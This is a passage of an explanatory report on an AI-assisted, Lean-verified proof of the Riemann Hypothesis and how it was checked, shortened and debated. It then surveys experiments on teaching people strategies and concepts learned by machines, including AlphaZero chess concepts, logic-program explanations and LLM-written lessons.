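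Specialists could follow the proof quickly. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, wrote a more concise version for experts, and outside specialists Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper. Others soon built on the result. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an October paper in which Knausgård raised the bound to 67.35%.

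### What Lean checks

Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. But on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found one by another method. Instead of a conventional paper, he posted a four-page note and a library of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI.

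To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you might ordinarily write a = 2k and b = 2m, conclude that a + b = 2(k + m), and stop. In Lean, the proof must also connect this to the definition of an even number and justify factoring out the 2. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks the logic for gaps. It accepts any step that follows from the axioms, the definitions and what the code has already proved, whether or not the step is illuminating.

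A proof that passes can still fail to establish what its author claims. For the Riemann proof, the checkers dealt with each of the main risks:

- The code might prove the wrong statement. Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described before the proof existed. Alpöge's code proves that statement.
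- It might contain a hidden assumption. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The kernel might have a bug. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland also ran separately written checkers. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, did so in just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files because they exceeded a limit on the number of steps, but accepted them after he raised the limit.
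- The files might contain malicious code that tampers with the checker. The checkers therefore also worked from an inert export, which contains the proof but can't run as a program.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying both the formal statement and the proof. Two organisations behind the software, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some additional checks were still running the next day and that the communities expect mathematicians to discuss and explain the new results further.

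An error now seems very unlikely, since several independent programs would all have to miss it. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but before awarding it requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

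### Where the argument came from

Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was proving a relative of the Riemann Hypothesis that concerns the number of solutions to equations in modular arithmetic. André Weil had already proved it in the early 1940s with much more advanced mathematics.

The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 5 has eight solutions with x and y between 0 and 4, where a rough guess would be five, one for each x. By the theorem, the difference can't exceed 2√5, or about 4.5. For a larger prime p, it can't exceed 2√p, so the error is at most about the square root, as with the primes.

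Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated root at each of them. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has roots at 1 and 2, each with multiplicity 3 because it is repeated three times. Its degree, or highest power of x, is 6. A nonzero polynomial can't have more roots than its degree, even counting repeats. So if there are N solutions, each a root of multiplicity M, and the polynomial has degree D, then N × M can't exceed D. N is therefore at most D/M, which is a tight limit when the multiplicity is high and the degree is modest.

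This is hard to copy for whole numbers. You can find a repeated root of a polynomial by differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate the number 12. The nearest substitute is repeated divisibility. A positive whole number that is divisible by 2 ten times over is at least 1,024, so proving that it is also below 1,000 gives a contradiction. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has set out the main argument of the new proof in 15 steps. Root.cz reports that one of the proof's central ideas is a conflict of this kind, between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be.

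Alpöge says he set the direction by combining two very different ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified setting and then finding the right setting for the full problem. He says Claude then made dozens of contributions that amazed him, and he singles out one about theta lifts, which are standard operations for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in the argument imitates one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, as IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports. If X is a million, the chain has 1,000 lifts.

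Serious work began on 6 October, and the breakthrough came on 15 November. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used. His account paraphrases a summary by Claude in places, so it is better evidence of what he contributed than of how Claude arrived at its suggestions. He also works for the company that makes Claude. Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role. He compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news article that the blog Off the Kuff reprints.

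The proof also uses other people's work that isn't credited in the code. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician in Zagreb whose team has written an account of the argument, told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that some key steps use results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić.

Much of the material is therefore familiar, and the strategy has a human precedent. The chain of √X lifts is the best candidate for a step that no person would have taken, because its length grows with the size of the problem. But a single example, chosen by an astonished colleague, is weak evidence that the search differed in kind from a human one. Other specialists would need to judge whether the step looks natural given the rest of the argument.

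### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Many news reports said the written proof would run to 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. On 23 November he said the figure was a joke (Techno-Science, 2026). According to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he explained that he finds enormous numbers funny. He also admitted that the Lean code, which is real, contains a lot of obvious rubbish.

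Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, produced with Claude, that prove the same main theorems as the original. On 26 November Rubinstein announced that he had finished checking the shorter of the two, and the checking programs had found no errors. Meanwhile, several people were translating the proof into ordinary mathematical language, most with a lot of help from AI. These are the main versions that Root.cz and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describe.

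| Version | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's original | Lean code | 17.4 million lines |
| Sernau's readable version | Lean code | about 300,000 lines |
| Sernau's compact version | Lean code | about 76,000 lines |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's account | Mathematical prose | 1,687 pages |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | Mathematical prose | 1,155 pages |
| Rubinstein's exposition | Mathematical prose, incomplete | 265 pages |
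| Jimmie Adriazola's account | Mathematical prose, some steps taken on trust | 73 pages |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | Mathematical prose | 45 pages |

The compact version is 99.6% shorter than the original, so nearly all of the original length came from how Claude wrote the proof, not from the depth of the argument. Shorter code isn't always easier to read, and the version that Sernau's team wrote for readers is about four times as long as the compact one. At 50 lines a page, the compact version would still fill about 1,500 pages, close to the length of the two fullest prose accounts.

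The shorter accounts are brief partly because they omit material. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini, AI systems from three companies, in writing his 265-page exposition, and several of its intermediate results still lack a proof that people can readily follow. Adriazola lists the steps that his version does not prove.

Slijepčević says that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours of the announcement but covered only the easiest 15 to 20% of the proof. The hardest part was the exact construction of an object called the theta tower, and he thinks the most valuable ideas are there. Several dozen AI agents spent four days working through it for his team, and mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep the agents from getting lost.

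He now thinks a professional mathematician could read and check the whole proof, though it would probably take several years. If he is right, mathematicians can follow the proof at least step by step, even though it is unfamiliar. According to Root.cz, nobody had done this by the end of November, so his view remains an expert's estimate.

### A rival proof without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Masullo had also been working on a proof. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on it and had not used AI. His draft was about 940 pages long. Brian Conrad, his doctoral supervisor, said the approach was completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, and thought it credible and without major gaps. Masullo said the draft was not ready to submit or circulate.

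About 90 people then worked with coding agents to translate the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some may be slips that Masullo can repair. A more serious problem is that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, so the draft doesn't prove the hypothesis until Masullo proves that step independently.

Comparing the two approaches reveals little about how human and machine methods differ, because one mathematician's approach may not represent the range of approaches people would take, and a human also directed the successful argument. The comparison does show that an argument's readability is not a reliable guide to its correctness. An experienced number theorist found Masullo's draft credible despite its missing step, and Alpöge and Claude's proof passed every completed check before anyone had understood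 it.

### Whether a proof must be intelligible

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can understand, share and gain insight from. On this view, an argument that nobody understands isn't a proof, even if a computer has verified it. They point out that a reader who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

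Lean weakens that argument but doesn't remove it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code themselves, so they had to trust the checking programs but not his word. Mathematicians who follow a written proof also rely on others, because they routinely use theorems from outside their own fields, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that written proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. The classification of finite simple groups, proved entirely by people, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, far more than one person could comfortably check.

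Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, the code that Alpöge released on 20 November could fail to be a proof that day and become one years later, once enough people understood it, without anyone changing it. It seems clearer to say that he released a proof that people did not yet understand. De Toffoli and Duede are still right that something important was missing. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, said that almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis and that mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true. A few days after the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said that they still didn't know.

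Tao had anticipated this situation in August, when he wrote that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, persuading other mathematicians to absorb it, and making the result part of the standard theory, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. For the Riemann Hypothesis, finding the proof took about six weeks and certifying it took a day, but explaining it had only begun.

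A column in The New Indian Express quotes him as saying of the proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and comparing the work to strip-mining. The column doesn't say when he made the remark. His criticism would be fair for the first few days, when there was little to read except code and partial outlines. It was less convincing by the end of November, because Rubinstein's 15 steps identify an idea that other number theorists can examine.

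The rapid shortening is weaker evidence against Tao than it might seem, because Claude did much of the work of reducing 17 million lines to 76,000, and people learn nothing from a shorter file unless they read it. AI systems also wrote much of the prose, and Tao finds that such prose often explains trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. He argues that even good AI prose can be too smooth. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty was, and polishing can remove these clues.

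Better evidence of understanding would be people applying the ideas to something new. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to zeta functions for some larger number systems, though the result so far assumes that three published theorems hold in the form the company used. The extension shows that the method applies to more than one problem, but it is weaker evidence of what people have learned because an AI company produced it.

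OpenAI proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis, which says that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of some vertical line where the real part is less than 1. This is much weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb{Q}(i)$* (Ji, 2026) gives a proof that is meant to be shorter and more readable, with the line at 599/600. OpenAI's proof used sums built from cube roots of 1, and Ji replaced them with sums built from fourth roots. This change requires knowing which parts of the argument matter and which could be different. Lamzouri's new proof of the August bound, which followed the original within weeks, may also be evidence of such knowledge.

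Slijepčević says mathematicians agree that the present proof of the full hypothesis is not the elegant one they want. Several attractive partial proofs exist, each missing one or two pieces, and he hopes an idea within Alpöge and Claude's argument will complete one of them. Stepanov's elementary proof of Weil's theorem took more than 25 years to appear.

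## Experiments in teaching people what machines have found

A person can check every line of a proof without being able to use its ideas on another problem. Teaching people a machine's method and then setting them new problems tests more directly whether they can learn it. Donald Michie included such a test in the three standards for machine learning he proposed in 1988, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong standard if it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach people well enough that they outperform others who studied the data alone.

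*Learning to Play* places AlphaGo and most modern machine learning at the weak level. Go players learned from AlphaGo's games, but they had to work out the reasons for its moves themselves.

### Rules that people could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong standard on people for the first time. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples it has been given and none of the negative ones. To measure understanding, they adapted the reading tests that schools give to children. People study some rules briefly, then answer questions whose answers follow from them. One of their illustrations looks like this in plainer notation:

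```
p(X, Y)   if  p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  X is the father of Y, or X is the mother of Y
```

The predicate p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, so p holds between John and Harry.

In the main experiment, people who saw only examples of a relation could not learn it, but people who were given the definition learned by a program called Metagol could apply it correctly. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. In this report's terms, such relations are unfamiliar rather than inaccessible. The result has little bearing on neural networks, though, because Metagol produces a short definition that people can read directly, while what a neural network has learned must be extracted from millions of weights.

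### When an explanation made people worse

A correct explanation can also do harm. Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people the Island Game, which, like number scrabble, is equivalent to noughts and crosses. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

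A logic program called MIPlain had learned rules for winning noughts and crosses in one, two or three moves. The rules rely on "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. Everyone in the experiment learned what a pair was, answered 15 questions, studied nine training examples with the correct answers, and then answered 15 more questions. Half of them also received MIPlain's rules, in words and pictures, with the training examples. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose first scores were neither very high nor very low.

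| Position | MIPlain's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Leave yourself two pairs and your opponent none | Better scores than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that your opponent has to block it and you can then win in two | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

Ann's win at number scrabble followed both of the longer rules. She took 2, which made one pair and forced Bob to take 5. She then took 6, which left her with two pairs and Bob with none.

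Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if people can absorb it and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. Applying the rule for winning in one move is no easier than looking for the winning move, so the rule didn't help. The rule for winning in three was too long to absorb, and people who remember half of a rule may do worse than people who never saw it.

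Ai and colleagues measure a rule's length by the number of rules someone would have to search through to find it. A learned rule consists of clauses, each a single if-then statement. MIPlain's building blocks allow up to 32ⁿ rules with n clauses. The rule for winning in two moves has two clauses, so it is one of about a thousand. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full, so it is one of about 34 billion. They estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could handle two clauses and a group of university students could handle four.

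The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The estimate of two clauses came from the same experiment whose scores it is meant to explain, so it needs to be tested on new people. The comparison among students included only nine people, two of whom studied alone. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because the adults already knew the game and the schoolchildren had too much to take in.

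Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a failed lesson as evidence that a method is inaccessible to people. Forcing a block and then making two threats is an ordinary plan that many people use, yet one short session made learners worse at it.

Teaching skills in a better order may help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no background in programming to sort objects by weight using a balance. The method was merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. People who learned to merge two sorted lists before they tried sorting did better than people who learned in the opposite order. Some worked out for themselves that they could divide the problem into parts, and those who also saw explanations of a program's rules adapted their strategies more successfully. A seven-clause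 rule that people fail to learn when it is taught all at once might therefore be teachable in stages, although this experiment didn't test that on the Island Game.

### Finding a concept that AlphaZero has and people may not

All these lessons began with explicit rules that a program had produced. AlphaZero, the chess program that learned by self-play, produces no such rules, so researchers have to find its ideas before anyone can teach them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find them without starting from concepts that people had already named.

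They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. Layer 19, one of the layers they studied, produces a list z of 16,384 numbers for each position. A direction v is a list of weights, one for each number in z. As with a probe, multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives v·z, a score for how strongly the concept is present.

A probe would need positions that someone had labelled. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. When AlphaZero searches ahead, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. If it prefers the chosen line because of some concept, then that concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. The optimisation therefore looks for the direction with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, that satisfies

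v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activity t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same depth of a rejected line. They reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. (As written, a direction made entirely of zeros would pass, so a working version has to require some margin or fix the direction's size.)

Suppose a layer produced only three numbers. They are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1) along the chosen line, and (2, 3, 1) and then (3, 2, 4) along the rejected line. The direction (0, 1, 0) uses only the middle number and scores the chosen line higher both times, 5 to 3 and 6 to 2. The direction (1, 1, 0) also works, but its weights add up to 2 instead of 1, so the optimisation selects the simpler (0, 1, 0).

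Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people already have. Directions for strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles ranked 92% of unseen cases correctly at layer 19, but directions for the concepts in Stockfish's formulas ranked only 76% correctly. Shifting AlphaZero's activity slightly along a theme's direction also made it solve more puzzles on that theme, so the directions can affect its play, at least for concepts with human names.

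### Two filters

The search for new concepts began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. In these positions, the stronger version was using something AlphaZero had learned late in training. The search produced many candidate concepts, but many were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

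The researchers first tested whether AlphaZero could teach the concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. They trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of these positions, then tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Training on a small set of well-chosen positions brought a student to a level that would have taken at least 10,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

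This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link this figure to the requirement that the student start below 20%. That requirement would also exclude ideas that earlier versions already had, so the figure isn't the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are impossible to teach.

The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and counted the independent directions in the network's activity for each set. At layer 19 there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each candidate from the directions found in one set or the other, and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining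 candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

The novelty filter compares two sets of activity from AlphaZero's network, so it judges novelty by how that network responds to positions people have reached, not by what people know. It could therefore count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely get to play it.

### The four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took the test. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines it had calculated. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, without names. The counts in brackets correspond to those percentages.

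| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, the natural developing move. But the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one critical line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and could explain what it provoked. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

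Another concept involved giving up material for space and active pieces. The lesson on it seems to have failed. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a later puzzle because Black appeared able to keep the extra material.

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. But the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study had no control group to rule this out. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have been one way to check.

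The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster might start looking for quiet, unnatural moves in any position, and that alone would raise the score. The researchers had guarded against this with the student network, by training a comparison student on random positions, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. Without one, the experiment doesn't meet Michie's ultra-strong standard, which requires learners to beat people who studied without the machine's help. (Kramnik had also worked on AlphaZero before, so its style was not new to everyone.)

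Other features of the test could have hidden real learning. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. They also had limited time to absorb ideas they described as complicated.

The selection of concepts limits the conclusion more than the number of players does. Every concept shown to the grandmasters had already proved teachable to a network and could be expressed as a simple direction. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but it can't show how much. A concept that a network learns easily may still be hard for a person, and one that the filters removed might have been easy to teach in another form.

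The concepts look less alien than the method of finding them. Schut and colleagues could relate them to familiar ones, such as space, king safety and rook activity. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in how it weighs these. It gives less weight to material, switches readily between the two sides of the board and doesn't favor quick wins, because its training never rewarded them. Human players, by contrast, simplify a good position to reduce the risk of a mistake. On this account, the grandmasters were learning when to set aside rules of thumb they already understood.

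### Whether a discovery survives being passed on

A few experts can learn something without it becoming common knowledge. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether a machine's strategy would persist among people after the machine was gone.

The 1,155 participants played a game on networks of nodes joined by links. Each player made ten moves, and each move along a link changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to take losing links early, because only those led to the links worth 400 points. People tend to avoid losses and take the best immediate reward, so the researchers expected few participants to find this strategy.

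The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations all the players were human, and in the other 15 the first generation included three programs that had trained on the game by reinforcement learning. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves on a few networks, and then recorded their own play for the next generation. People knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Every network was different, so nobody could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

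In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Where machines had taken part, 90% of the next generation chose to learn from a machine, and at least one person in every population learned the best strategy. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of these 15 populations.

In the generation that learned directly from the machines, people scored about 405 points more than people in the all-human populations. In the last generation, the advantage was about 229 points. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the decline may not be real, but some decline would not be surprising, because the strategy had died out in six populations.

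The researchers also asked players to describe their strategy in writing, but didn't show these descriptions to later players. In each generation after the machines, about 30% to 50% of players mentioned accepting losses on purpose, so they evidently understood the idea. The rest may have understood it without saying so, followed it imperfectly, or never learned it.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. People must be unlikely to find it by themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and its advantage must be easy to recognise. They explored these conditions in a simulation where machines found strategies 1,000 times as readily as people. The machines had a lasting benefit only for strategies that were hard for people to find and moderately hard to pass on. When each learner copied someone at random instead of a high scorer, the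 machines made no lasting difference.

The strategy in the experiment fits in one sentence and relies on a familiar principle, giving up something now to gain more later. The machines' advantage also came from more practice, since they trained on 1,000 networks while people in the first generation managed about six. The experiment is good evidence about how discoveries spread, but it can't show whether people would preserve a fundamentally different kind of method. Grandmasters needed long analysis to follow some of AlphaZero's ideas, and a chain of five learners could easily lose them.

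The third condition is easy to overlook. Players in this game saw each other's average scores, but in medicine or engineering it can take years to find out that a strange method works better. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast Go with protein folding, where the program AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than people can. Biologists use its predictions, but so far its success hasn't given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

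### Go after AlphaGo

Go is the best natural test of these ideas because a whole community of experts has had years to absorb a machine's moves. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that AlphaGo's innovations have significantly improved people's play. They also cite work on opening moves in which the changes were subtler and look less alien when compared with the longer history of the game.

Better play doesn't by itself show that players understand the new moves. Every game starts from an empty board, so a professional can memorise the openings a program plays most often and gain an advantage without knowing why they work. Memorisation helps less later in the game, when nearly every position is new, so improvement there would be stronger evidence of understanding. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a player who reviews games with a strong program finds out about every mistake and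 could improve through better practice without adopting any of the program's method.

A more telling test would resemble the change of target in number scrabble. Researchers could show professionals pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, so that a fashionable move is excellent in one and poor in the other. Players who had only memorised the move would tend to choose it in both. Those who understood it would know when not to play it, and might be able to explain what the difference in stones had changed. David Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of ordinary Go knowledge, but this could be true whether players have memorised the move or understood it.

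### New words

Part of the difficulty may be that people lack words for machine concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim warn that a human name can disguise a machine's category, and propose coining new words. Schut and colleagues agree that communicating such concepts may require new language, but avoided the problem by relying on grandmasters to generalise from examples.

There is some evidence that names matter. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people's understanding of a logic program depended both on its complexity and on whether it contained anonymous symbols, such as the p1 that stood for "parent" in the example above. Replacing p1 with "parent" doesn't change the logic, but it lets readers use what they already know.

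That remedy isn't available for a concept that no one has met before. A new word for it would at first mean as little to people as p1, and they would have to learn its meaning from a definition or examples before it could help them. "Pair" worked this way in the Island Game. To win in two moves, you have to find a move after which your opponent can't win at once and can't stop you from winning on your next turn. Players who know the word can find that move by counting pairs instead of imagining each possible reply. Both groups learned the word, so the experiment didn't measure how much it helped, but it shows how a good term can make a method easy enough to use.

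### Language models as teachers

In most of these experiments, people wrote the lessons or adapted them from a program's rules. Language models could do this for many more subjects. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations written by these models would meet Michie's standard.

The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. If p is the share of possible faults on the smaller side of the division, the expected information from a test is

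H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, the maximum, while a test that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54 bits.

A logic program learned this strategy from a few circuits. Two language models trained on computer code translated its rules into English, and a third combined their versions into one explanation. Other runs produced alternatives. Three models acting as judges rated the generated explanations above the templates people had written for earlier experiments. The researchers then checked the best-rated explanations by hand. For one of the three lessons, they had to pass over several high-scoring explanations that ignored the circuit's structure, a serious mistake.

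Of the 144 people in the human trial, 40 studied alone, 62 received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The participants then chose tests for new circuits and for two disguised versions of the same problem, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. In their preregistered analysis, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks.

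In a further analysis, Ai and colleagues found that people who had started well did better on circuits with the experts' explanations than with the models' explanations or none. The researchers think the models' explanations were too long for the task, which would be consistent with the cognitive window. They chose this comparison after the main analysis had found nothing, and it involved only 56 people, so it needs repeating.

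The trial is also weaker evidence against machine teachers than it first appears. The experts' explanations had no significant benefit across the whole group either, so the lessons may have been too short, or the task too easy to learn alone, for any explanation to help much. The models that wrote the chosen explanations, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better lessons. The judges' mistake is harder to dismiss. They gave high marks to explanations that had no measurable effect on learning, so a developer who trained a machine teacher on such ratings could end up with one whose explanations are pleasant to read but don't help people learn.

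These lessons were also fixed texts, so learners couldn't question them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. A grandmaster who thought Black could keep the extra material could then play that line and find out why it fails.

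## Arguments on whether methods converge and whether people could grasp them

Teaching experiments cover only a few methods from a few machines. Two theoretical debates apply to the rest. One is about whether good learners should end up with similar methods, and the other is about whether a machine could have a concept that people cannot form.

### Human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces the character of human thought to three limits. People have one short life to learn in, well under a million hours, they have one brain with fixed processing power, and they can't copy its contents into another brain. Developers can give a program more data or processors, and they can copy a trained network exactly. Griffiths estimates that one person would need more than 5,000 years to say aloud, without a break, the text used to train GPT-3,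 a 2020 language model.

Human limits help to explain how people think and share knowledge. People learn from little data, so they need strong expectations about what the answer will look like. Because their brains have fixed capacity, they do well to break a problem into parts and aim for subgoals. They also can't copy knowledge directly from one person to another, so they have to teach, talk and write.

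Griffiths uses the example of Rubik's cube, which can be solved from any starting position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take about 50, because their methods pass through subgoals, such as completing one side, and use a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. A short booklet can describe such a method. The shortest solutions have so little pattern that Griffiths describes them as sitting in a gigantic lookup table. He explains alien-looking Go moves in a similar way. A program that picks a move for a small expected advantage many moves later doesn't need a subgoal, so an expert who looks for the move's purpose may not find one.

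If this is right, a difference in amount can become a difference in kind. Someone with a million times the memory could work through the booklet faster, but would have no reason to use it. But the argument also implies that machines will develop human-like methods when they face human-like limits, and every real machine has some limits. A direct test would be to train the same system under tighter and looser limits and check whether subgoals appear only under the tighter ones.

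Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues (2017) drew a similar contrast in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. After about 924 hours of play, a reinforcement learning network called DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester with two hours of practice. Later versions came close to the human score, but still with hundreds of hours of practice. Lake and colleagues argued that people start with a basic grasp of objects and other minds, and build causal models whose parts they can reuse. A person who understands Frostbite can switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while DQN would need retraining.

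DQN started from random weights, whereas the human tester had spent decades looking at solid objects. Current language models can switch to a new goal when given one sentence of instructions, so the inability to switch was a limitation of DQN and similar systems, not of machine learning in general. The difference in training experience remains, but it doesn't settle whether the finished methods differ.

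### Why different learners might still agree

The other argument for divergence is that many models can fit the same data. If a learner sees that 1 goes with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, the rule "repeat the number" fits, but so does x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which turns 4 into 10. Multiplying the added part by any number gives a rule that also fits. This proves that alternatives exist, but training might never produce them. The networks that learned different procedures for modular addition are better evidence, because training did produce those alternatives.

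Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, accept that networks can agree on all their training data and still differ inside. They nevertheless think that representations are converging, for three reasons:

- A representation that is good enough for a hundred tasks is also good enough for any ten of them. Adding tasks can therefore shrink the set of adequate representations but never enlarge it.
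- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it.
- Training favours simple fits to the data, and does so more strongly in larger networks. In the example above, it would favour repeating the number.

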